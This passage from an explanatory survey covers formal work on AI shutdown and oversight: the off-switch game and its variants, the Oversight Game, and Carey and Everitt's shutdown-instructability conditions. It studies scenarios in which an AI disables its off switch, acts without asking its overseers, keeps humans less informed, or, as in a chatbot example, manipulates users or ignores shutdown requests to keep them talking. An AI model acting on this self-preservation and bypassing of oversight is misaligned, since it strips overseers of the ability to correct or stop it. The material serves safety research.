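Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because people state the goals in terms of what really happens. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and still achieve the chosen result as well as any agent could, since it has unlimited time and will eventually press the button often enough. It may never find out that it has succeeded. It only needs to get the first choice right, and for that it needs the probability. If people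 stated the goals in terms of what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if delay carried a penalty.

### How much one goal reveals

An agent with a single goal reveals much less about its environment. An optimal policy conveys n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, or 200 bits for 100 states and 4 actions. A full description of that environment takes 39,600 separate probabilities, so the policy leaves nearly all of the detail undetermined.

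Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, derive the figure from a symmetry. If one policy is the best in an environment, any other policy can be made the best by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore the best in an equal share of environments, and there are almost no ties. If all environments are initially equally likely, learning which policy is best leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments possible, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

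The result holds even for an agent that cares only about its reward in the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is compatible with what Richens and colleagues proved about one-step agents, because the two results measure different things. For example, learning that the first button is better than the second rules out half of the possibilities, but the first button's probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the second button's could be even lower.

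Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is exactly optimal, has no memory and doesn't randomise, and that the agent sees the whole state. They leave open how much could be learned from a nearly optimal policy.

### When feedback can replace prediction

The thermostat can work without prediction because it adjusts one quantity towards a fixed target, its errors show up within a minute, and it can correct them in the next. It also helps that the heating always raises the temperature and is strong enough for the weather.

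A thermostat with a dial can hold any temperature its owner chooses, and it needs no more information to hold 18 °C than 22 °C. Having many goals requires a model only if the controller has to commit to a choice before it sees the outcome. For example, Richens and colleagues' robot has to choose its bet before the first press, and Wentworth's regulator has to decide what to remember before it learns the ticket's price.

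Suppose the owner of a holiday cottage wants it to be at 20 °C when guests arrive at six, and doesn't want to pay for more heating than necessary. The cottage is at 8 °C and warms by 0.2 °C a minute, so the heating should come on at five. A thermostat can't work this out, because it has no information about how fast the cottage warms. If the heating starts at half past five, the cottage will be at 14 °C when the guests arrive, and no later correction can change that. The owner can learn the right start time by trial and error if guests come every week, but needs to know the warming rate in advance if they come only once.

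When errors are slow or irreversible, a controller can't safely wait for them and has to act on their causes. It therefore also needs some way, built in or worked out, of getting from the cause to the right response. The cow's skin, for example, can detect cold air before the blood cools, but this is useful only because the cow's response fits the effect the cold air is about to have.

### People who oversee an AI system

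Some oversight works like a thermostat. If an AI system sorts a company's invoices into folders, staff can look through the folders every evening and move any that are in the wrong place. They don't need to know why the system makes mistakes or which invoice it will misfile next. If the system also pays the invoices, staff may not find a mistake until after the money has gone.

The theorems about general agents don't show that overseers need a complete model of the AI. For an overseer, the AI is part of the environment. Richens and colleagues' result would apply to overseers only if they could steer the AI to nearly any sequence of outcomes, about as reliably as anyone could. Most overseers want much less. They may need only to prevent a few kinds of harm, and how much they have to predict depends on how quickly those harms appear and whether anyone can reverse them.

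The proofs also assume that the transition probabilities never change. Updating an AI system changes how it responds, so what overseers learned about the old version may mislead them. Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is little help to them, because it allows an agent to succeed without finding out that it has, whereas overseers have to decide when to step in and when to stop.

Richens and colleagues also suggest using their theorem to extract a model of the environment from a capable AI system, then using that model to check whether the system's plans are safe. So far they have done this only in small artificial environments, and the guarantee depends on the AI's competence at each of the bets. An AI that deliberately chose badly would give people a false model. Even an accurate model would describe only how the environment responds to the AI's actions, such as what happens in a chemical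 plant when the AI opens a valve. People could use it to judge an action the AI has proposed, but to predict which action the AI will choose, they would also need to know its goal.

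## An AI with an off switch and private information

A lock or a vehicle behaves the same way whether or not anyone is trying to control it, but an AI agent has its own policy, which may take into account that people can switch it off. Some people have argued that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro and others have replied that nearly any goal provides a reason, because a machine can't achieve its goal while it is off.

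### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute as a simple game between a human and an AI. The AI can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether the action is good for them. The human knows, but can't write down their preferences in full for the AI to follow.

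Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the human, and that switching off is worth 0.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | +2 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting is the best choice because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

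The result depends on the human's decision being informative. If lightning were as likely to switch the AI off as the human is, waiting would be worth half of 0.5, or 0.25, and the AI would do better to act at once. An AI that treated the human as another source of random interruptions would therefore disable the switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

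½ × 2 × (1 − p) − ½ × 1 × p = 1 − 1.5p

Acting at once is still worth 0.5, so the AI stops deferring once p exceeds one third, because the human's objection is then no longer a good enough reason to stop. If the human errs one time in five, an objection lowers the chance that the action is good from one half to one fifth, and the action's expected value falls to −0.4. If the human errs two times in five, the expected value after an objection is still +0.2, and an AI that aims to benefit the human would go ahead.

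*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the value of waiting that holds for any beliefs the AI may have about the action and the human. This value is the good the human lets through minus the harm the human lets through. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the harm the human would stop but loses the good the human would block. Whether the AI has a reason to disable the switch therefore depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. If the human approves every bad action, the AI has no such reason, because waiting is worth the same 0.5 as acting. It does have one if the human never approves a bad action but blocks more than half of the good ones.

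The AI's confidence matters as much as the human's accuracy, as the same payoffs show.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | The AI defers if the human errs less than | Otherwise the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.2 | 18% of the time | switches itself off |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | acts |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5% | acts |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% | acts |

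An AI that is certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. This can be the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the AI uses its own confidence to decide whether to defer, so an AI that is wrongly certain will treat a competent adult the same way.

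People are also less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means the human is less reliable. If β is 1, the human in the example wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time and wrongly approves the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.75, so the AI defers.

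If the AI's belief about the value of the action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the AI is uncertain and the human's decisions follow the value of the action.

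Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't make it as uncertain as possible to ensure that it defers without making it less useful. Extra uncertainty made the AI more willing to wait but worse at choosing which action to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that people can safely turn an AI off, that it neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. An AI with too much uncertainty would fail the last requirement.

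The game also assumes that asking takes none of the human's time or attention. An AI that is 90% sure of its action gains only 0.1 by consulting a perfect human, so it will stop asking if the time and attention each question takes are worth more than that to the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses how the best strategies change when sending a message reduces the payoff. It also confirms that, when the human has limited rationality, an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

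### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each player sees only part of the state, but both still want the same outcome. The human is perfectly rational, meaning they make the best decision they can with the information they have.

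In their first example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which they know and the AI doesn't. The AI has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. The AI knows which it is and the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both players:

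| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the AI always asks first. A human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse. A human with version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, which averages +2, so they agree. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

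The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the legacy code now runs on version 1.0 as well. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. So in optimal play, an AI sometimes acts without asking a rational human who shares its goal.

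When the AI asks about every piece of code, the human on version 1.0 makes no mistake. They know that refusing is right for one kind of code and wrong for the other, but not which kind they have, just as the holder of the lock knows that some code opens it but not which one. Under the better policy, the AI asks only when the code is modern, so the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

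If what the AI sees adds nothing to what the human sees, always deferring is optimal, even if the human doesn't know the whole state. If instead the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, never deferring is optimal. In a related result, Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) shows that an AI that learns a human's preferences will shut down whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to, provided, among other things, that the AI knows what the human has observed.

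### More information, less deference

Between these extremes, giving either player more information never lowers the payoff they can achieve together, as long as both use it optimally. But it can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with another variant of the file example, which has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
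|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask and for the human to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A without asking and to ask about type B, which the human refuses only on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 1.33, but the AI now asks only half the time. If the AI still asked every time, the better-informed human would raise the average payoff to 1.17. Gaining the other 0.17 requires the human to give up the decision about type A.

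Giving the AI less information can also backfire by making it ask permission less often. In another example, an assistant can try to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The attempt always helps a novice, but it helps an expert only if there are many bugs. An AI that can see whether there are few, some or many bugs asks first when there are few or some. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, because an expert who refused help in the other cases would lose more from the fixes they missed than they gained from the ones they avoided.

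If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is optimal. In the first file example, the AI could tell the human which kind of code it had, and the human would then choose correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. But the human could also tell the AI the version number, and the AI would then choose correctly every time without asking. The average payoff is 2 either way, so it gives no reason to prefer having the human decide.

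Limited communication can reduce deference further. Suppose an AI is considering one of three equally likely software updates, and the human knows which of four equally likely machines the update is for.

| | Update X | Update Y | Update Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the AI can't say which update it has, its best policy is always to ask, and the human agrees only on machine 4. The average payoff is 2.5. If the AI can send one of two messages, the best plan is to use one for X and the other for Y, and to install Z without asking. This raises the average payoff to 3.25. Always asking would yield at most 3.17, because Z would have to share a message with X or Y. With three messages, always asking is again the best policy, and the average payoff is 3.58. Garber and colleagues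 prove that adding a single message can change an AI's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Much of this depends on the human understanding the AI's policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's asking. Such a human can make worse decisions with more information. In one example, the AI asks only about actions it has already screened. A human who sees more of the state doesn't account for the screening and refuses a good action, because actions like it would be bad on average without screening. The average payoff is 0.33 when the human sees more of the state and 0.5 when they see less, so an AI that shares this human's goal may have a reason to keep them less informed.

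Garber and colleagues built these small examples to prove that such effects are possible, not to show how often similar situations arise in practice. The researchers also show that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An AI and a human may therefore never find the plan in which bypassing the human leads to a better outcome.

### The Oversight Game

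The games so far last for one decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, consider a long series of decisions in which people can't check everything. The AI has already learned to do a task, and nobody retrains it. Before each step, a second policy chooses whether the AI should "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human chooses at the same time whether to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
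|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The AI's action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent settings in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so human intervention depends on the AI's incentive to ask.

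The main guarantee is that if the AI benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the human is no worse off. This requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which each player's expected total reward is the sum of a shared quantity, called the potential, and a private term that the player's own policy can't change. It also requires the "ask-burden" condition, which says that the human's private term doesn't fall when the AI asks less often.

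Switching to "play" can't change the AI's private term, so if the AI benefits, the potential must have risen. The human gains the same increase in potential, and by the second condition the human's private term does not fall, so the human is at least as well off as before.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones when the AI asks or the human oversees. The guarantee is then true by definition, because anything that raises the AI's reward raises the human's by the same amount. This protects a real person only if the reward includes what they care about.

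The guarantee weakens if the rewards differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A switch to "play" that benefits the AI can then reduce the human's discounted total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.01, the loss can be up to 4, which is 400 times κ.

Overman and Bayati also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without making it unsafe. But the players may not find it. Suppose that the AI is about to do something unsafe, with a penalty of 50 for the unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. These are the shared rewards for that step:

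| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both do best if the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the AI always plays and the human always trusts, neither can avoid the loss of 50 by changing policy alone. If only the AI switched to asking, or only the human switched to overseeing, the change would lower the payoff by 0.1 and have no other effect, so neither switches. This is one way people could passively lose control of an AI that shares their goal.

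The players avoided this trap in Overman and Bayati's experiments. The first experiment used the same penalty and costs. An AI learned a route through a grid world, and the experimenters then put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but not plan a route, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. The share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The AI and the human learned to ask and oversee in 28% of steps, down from about half.

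In the second experiment, an AI used tools such as email and smart locks to carry out vague instructions. After training on 114 scenarios, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps in 30 new ones and at 3.9% of the safe steps. Its overseer intervened at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. But the overseer was another language model, and the experimenters had built the scenarios so that a risky step always became safe if the AI asked and the overseer intervened. The experiment showed that two models can learn to coordinate, but it did not test whether a person would recognise the danger or know what to do about it.

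### An AI with a different goal

In the off-switch game, the AI defers because the human's decision helps it achieve its own goal, which is to benefit the human. Suppose instead that an action is worth 1 to the AI regardless of how it affects the human, and that the human would approve it half the time. Acting at once is worth 1 to the AI, while waiting is worth only 0.5. A better-informed human doesn't change this, since the AI has no use for what they know. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point about any AI that treats its goal as settled, since human intervention can only interfere with such an AI's pursuit of that goal.

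An AI may also have the wrong goal because of a mistake in its design. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an AI that learns what people want from their behaviour can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if there is an error in the range of goals it considers possible. For example, if a programmer's error makes the AI certain that an action is worth +2 to the human when it is really worth −1, the AI will assume that the human is mistaken to object. The argument for deference therefore fails for AIs with such errors, which are the ones that most need an off switch.

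Even an AI with the right goal will try to prevent a human's decision if it expects the decision to be wrong. Wängberg and colleagues point out that a human who chooses wrongly behaves just like a rational opponent who wants the opposite of what is good for the human. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that an AI obeys a shutdown command only because the command is evidence of what is best.

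Carey thinks people should also study systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task reward. An AI built this way would leave its off switch working even when it expected the human to choose badly, so the switch would work whether or not the AI was right about the human. In the first example, if the human errs 40% of the time, leaving the switch working lowers the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.4.

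### Bypassing people for their own good

It is debatable whether an AI that bypasses a poorly informed human for their benefit has taken control from them. When the AI runs legacy code without asking, a human on version 1.0 gets the file deletion they wanted but loses the chance to refuse it. Under the definition of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Overman and Bayati quote, people must be able to adjust or halt an AI that is "acting in unwanted ways". By that standard, the human has lost control of this decision, because they couldn't have stopped the deletion if they hadn't wanted it. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of setting goals and reliably achieving them, so by their definition the human may have gained control over the result.

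The answer also depends on who chose the policy. If the human told the AI to run legacy code without asking, and can withdraw that permission, they have delegated a decision and still control the arrangement. If the AI instead concluded that asking would lower the payoff, and disabled the switch, the human can no longer change the policy. This case fits Uuk and colleagues' description of active loss of control, in which a system circumvents its overseers, even though the AI means well and may do little or no harm.

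Another reason for caution, according to Garber and colleagues, is that the payoff in the game may not include everything the human cares about. Suppose that running legacy code on version 1.0 also destroys a backup worth 6 to the human, and the AI's payoff leaves this out. The true payoff is then −3 instead of +3. The AI's policy of running legacy code without asking is now worth 0.25 on average, while always asking is still worth 1. The AI would calculate that bypassing the human gains them 0.75, when it actually leaves them 0.75 worse off.

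## A chatbot that is asked to shut down

In the off-switch game, the AI defers because it shares the human's goal. A chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible has a different goal. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt use this chatbot as their main example in *Human Control*, where they work out how an AI must behave, whatever its goal, for people to keep control of it. To prolong a conversation, the chatbot can talk the user out of asking it to shut down, or it can ignore the request, for example by opening a new chat window.

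Carey and Everitt wanted a precise version of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

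### Causal influence diagrams and the do-operator

A causal influence diagram represents a situation as a set of nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. Some nodes are decisions, and an arrow into a decision means that the AI observes that quantity before choosing. The chatbot's diagram has six nodes:

- L, the user's values, which are 1 if the user is better off continuing and 0 if not, with equal probability;
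- M, the chatbot's decision to manipulate the user (1) or not (0);
- H, the user's request to continue (1) or to shut down (0);
- O, the chatbot's decision, after seeing the request, to continue (1) or shut down (0);
- S, which is 1 if the chatbot is still running and 0 if it has shut down;
- U, the value of the result to the user.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the rules that connect these variables. Without manipulation, H equals L, so users ask for what is good for them. With manipulation, they ask for the opposite. S equals O. U is 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If it continues, U is +1 for a user who values the conversation and −1 for one who doesn't.

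In this example, the chatbot always succeeds in shutting down if it decides to, but the general model separates O and S because they can differ. An AI may decide to stop but fail because it has already created helpers that keep going, or someone may shut it down regardless of what it decides.

The do-operator represents an intervention on a diagram. Writing do(H = 0) means replacing the rule that normally determines H with the fixed value 0, while leaving all the other rules unchanged. This separates the effects of a request from what someone can infer from it about the user. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone, only users who are better off stopping ask it to shut down, so anyone who observes that H is 0 can be certain that L is 0. But do(H = 0) is like a stranger typing the request on the user's keyboard. L is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the stranger's typing is unrelated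 to what the user values.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An AI is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The definition requires that if a shutdown request occurs, however it came about, the AI is certain to shut down, along with any helpers it has created. A chatbot that talks every user out of asking never disobeys a request, but Carey and Everitt count it as obedient only in a weaker sense, because the do-operator makes the definition also cover what would happen if a user asked anyway. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current models obeyed most of the stop requests inserted into their tasks, but none did so in every scenario. A smaller test, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), found that compliance differed between vendors.

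The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given the information available to them, shutting down has a higher expected value than letting the AI continue. A vigilant human may also request shutdown more often than necessary, so someone who always requests it is vigilant even if they know nothing.

Vigilance takes both kinds of knowledge that people loosely call "the model", because the expected value depends on what the AI will actually do. Suppose an AI agent gives the same reassuring summary before every job, but one job in four is worth −5 to the user and each of the others is worth 1. The average job is worth −0.5, so a vigilant user has to stop every job. If the user could tell from the summaries which jobs were harmful, they could stop only those, and the average would rise to 0.75, counting stopped jobs as 0. Better information lets people be vigilant without giving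 up so much of the AI's help.

An AI is cautious if always shutting down at this point would leave the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0. This average includes the effects of everything the AI did before the request.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Obedience concerns the intervention, caution concerns the harm that using it could cause, and vigilance concerns the human's information. The distinction between obedience and vigilance resembles the one between causal power and epistemic access in work on the EU's AI Act.

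### Removing one condition at a time

The chatbot can combine its two decisions in several ways.

| Chatbot's policy | Value to users better off stopping | Value to users better off continuing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't manipulate, never shuts down | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what users ask | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |

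A chatbot that never shuts down lacks only obedience. Its users know what they want and say so, but their requests have no effect. On average, they do no better than if the chatbot were off. If three-quarters of them were better off stopping, their average outcome would be −0.5.

Only vigilance is missing when a chatbot manipulates its users and then obeys them. The off switch works, but users who would be better off stopping no longer press it, so the average is again −0.5.

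Suppose that only caution is missing. The chatbot has gradually taken over a user's bills, diary and correspondence, and nobody else could pick them up. The user's utility would now be −10 if the chatbot shut down and −2 if it continued. The chatbot would stop at once if the user asked, and the user knows both figures. A vigilant user doesn't ask, because −2 is better than −10, and so ends up worse off than someone who never installed the chatbot.

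Caution has to be a separate requirement because neither a working switch nor perfect foresight solves this problem. The user can stop the chatbot but can no longer reach an outcome they would accept. An intervention gives a person little control if its consequences are unacceptable to them, even if it would work.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt call an AI beneficial if its expected value to the human is at least 0. They prove that every shutdown-instructable AI is beneficial. The proof compares the AI with an imaginary copy that behaves identically up to the request but then always shuts down.

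1. Take the cases in which the human's information favours shutdown. A vigilant human asks for it, and an obedient AI complies, so the AI does exactly as well as the copy.
2. In all other cases, the human's information doesn't favour shutdown. By definition, the AI's actual behaviour then has at least as high an expected value as shutting down, so the AI does at least as well as the copy.
3. Averaged over all cases, the AI therefore does at least as well as the copy. If the AI is cautious, the copy's expected value is at least 0, so the AI's is too.

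The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goal or on how rational the human is in other respects. Because the conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, people could in principle test for them without looking inside the AI. But the conditions apply to an AI and a human together, so the same chatbot may be shutdown instructable with an alert adult but not with someone who has stopped paying attention.

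The guarantee is also modest, since a chatbot that shuts down as soon as anyone opens it meets all three conditions. Caution depends on an average, so an AI can be cautious even if shutting it down would occasionally be disastrous. If shutdown leaves the user 1 unit better off in nineteen cases out of twenty and 10 units worse off in the other, the average is a gain of 0.45 units. But a user in the twentieth case has the same problem as the one whose chatbot had taken over the bills.

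### Serving users without leaving them in control

The last chatbot in the table manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. Its users all get the same result as they would from the honest, obedient chatbot. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human's information favours shutdown, whether or not the human asks for it. Both of these chatbots are shutdown aligned. A cautious, shutdown-aligned AI is beneficial, by the same proof as before, and has the practical advantage of not needing constant supervision.

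But a request to shut down makes the manipulating chatbot continue, so it isn't obedient. Its users' requests still have a reliable effect, and a user who knew the rule could get what they wanted by asking for the opposite. Most users don't know the rule, so they depend on the chatbot to interpret them correctly.

The chatbot can handle some changes in what users want. If a user who disliked the conversation comes to enjoy it, the manipulation still makes them ask for the opposite of what they want, so the chatbot can still infer what is good for them. It fails if the connection between wishes and requests changes. If users become immune to manipulation and ask for what they want, the chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, and its average value falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Carey and Everitt give the example of a user who comes to care only about getting their way. If compliance is worth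 +1 to this user and defiance −1, the chatbot scores −1 every time, while one that always shut down would comply half the time by chance and average 0.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that an AI agent that uses tools can be aligned with people's preferences in general and still fail to stop or change course when someone with authority tells it to.

In some circumstances, an AI can be shutdown aligned only if it lets people make an informed request and then follows it. Carey and Everitt prove this for a cautious AI that controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down in every case, and is sufficiently uncertain about what the human values. The theorem doesn't apply to the manipulating chatbot, because it can infer the user's values from the request and so isn't uncertain in the required way. When the theorem does apply, it guarantees only the weaker kind of obedience,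 which is obedience to requests that people actually make.

### Non-obstruction

One test of whether people control an AI is whether it would still serve them if they changed their minds. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of changes in a person's values, and in how the person behaves as a result, if after every one of those changes it still leaves the person at least as well off as shutting down would. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the person stays vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before.

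The two conditions imply non-obstruction. A change in the person's values or habits doesn't affect obedience, because do(H = 0) overrides whatever would normally lead them to make a request. Vigilance still holds by assumption. The first two steps of the earlier proof then show that the AI does at least as well as it would by shutting down.

For the converse, suppose the AI would ignore a request in some situation, however unlikely. Carey and Everitt imagine a person who makes the request in that situation and for whom being ignored is terrible. If it is terrible enough, the AI is worse for that person than shutting down would be. They make the same argument for a situation in which the person fails to ask when they should. The definitions require obedience and vigilance with certainty because even a rare exception could be very harmful to somebody.

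The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, so it excludes an important case that resembles passive loss of control. A user who has always enjoyed the chatbot counts as vigilant even if they have never thought about shutdown, because they have never had a reason to ask for it. If their tastes change but they keep chatting out of habit, they are no longer vigilant.

Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution. Once the chatbot had taken over the user's bills, leaving it on (−2) was better than shutting it down (−10), so it can be non-obstructive even though the user would have been better off if they had never used it.

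### How this differs from corrigibility

Shutdown instructability covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked for. The AI has to assist with shutdown, make sure the request takes effect, and stop any helpers it has created. But the definition rules out manipulation only when it would keep the human from requesting a needed shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to shut the AI down. Soares and colleagues would object to the attempt to manipulate, but Carey and Everitt's definition does not consider the AI's intentions.

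Other definitions of the shutdown problem disagree about whether an AI may influence the decision to shut it down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that an AI neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts. But to ensure vigilance, an AI may have to warn its user that it is going to make a mistake, and that warning may cause the button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown requests for a similar reason, since people may want an AI to encourage its own shutdown if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

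*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition that allows an AI to resist shutdown for a time, or influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later. The paper acknowledges that shutdown instructability avoids this problem.

### Training an AI to meet the conditions

Researchers had already proposed ways to remove an AI's incentive to resist shutdown. Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown request, so it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding one. The AI then plans as if no request will come, so it has no reason to maintain a switch that is useful only for shutdown, or to avoid creating helpers that won't stop. Causal indifference corrects this by having the AI plan for both cases, do(H = 0) and do(H = 1), while ignoring its influence on which one happens.

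Neither method gives the AI a reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both methods produce an AI that obeys every request but manipulates the human, who then sometimes fails to ask it to shut down when it should. The AI's behavior has an average value of −0.25, which is worse than shutting down.

Obedience may be the easiest condition to train for. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that rewards each action by how well it would have served the AI's original goal if the AI had rejected all updates. The AI therefore gains nothing by actually rejecting them. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models that wrote code, the resulting systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody intervened. But the method doesn't itself add vigilance or caution, which still depend on the original goal.

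*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can meet every criterion for corrigibility across a class of environments in which the AI can, among other things, shut down or tamper with its own reward.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that searches only among policies that meet their three conditions and picks the one that best achieves the designers' chosen objective. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns one. The conditions are hard to check because two of them, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true values. Designers who could write those values down could build an AI that maximised them, and would have much less need for a shutdown request. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people from mistakes in describing those values.

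Some existing methods may come close to ensuring vigilance and caution without a full account of anyone's values. Developers could support vigilance by training an AI to explain the consequences of its plans, having other AIs debate them, or using interpretability tools to detect lies. They could support caution by penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of the certainty their theorem requires, and leave open which would come close enough to be safe in practice. Carey writes in his thesis that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, particularly how to give an AI an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

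Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though it doesn't depend on anyone's values. For a simple system, cutting the power is enough. But suddenly stopping an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off an AI that has delegated its work to other agents may not stop that work. Carey and Everitt suggest that an AI should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back to its user responsibly. A responsible handover may take time, however, and the AI is still running until it is complete.

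## Fine-tuning a language model with unpredicted results

Besides shutting a language model down, developers can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of what they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behaviour depends. A few thousand examples can change that behaviour drastically, but the change may go well beyond anything in the examples.

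### Insecure code and broad misalignment

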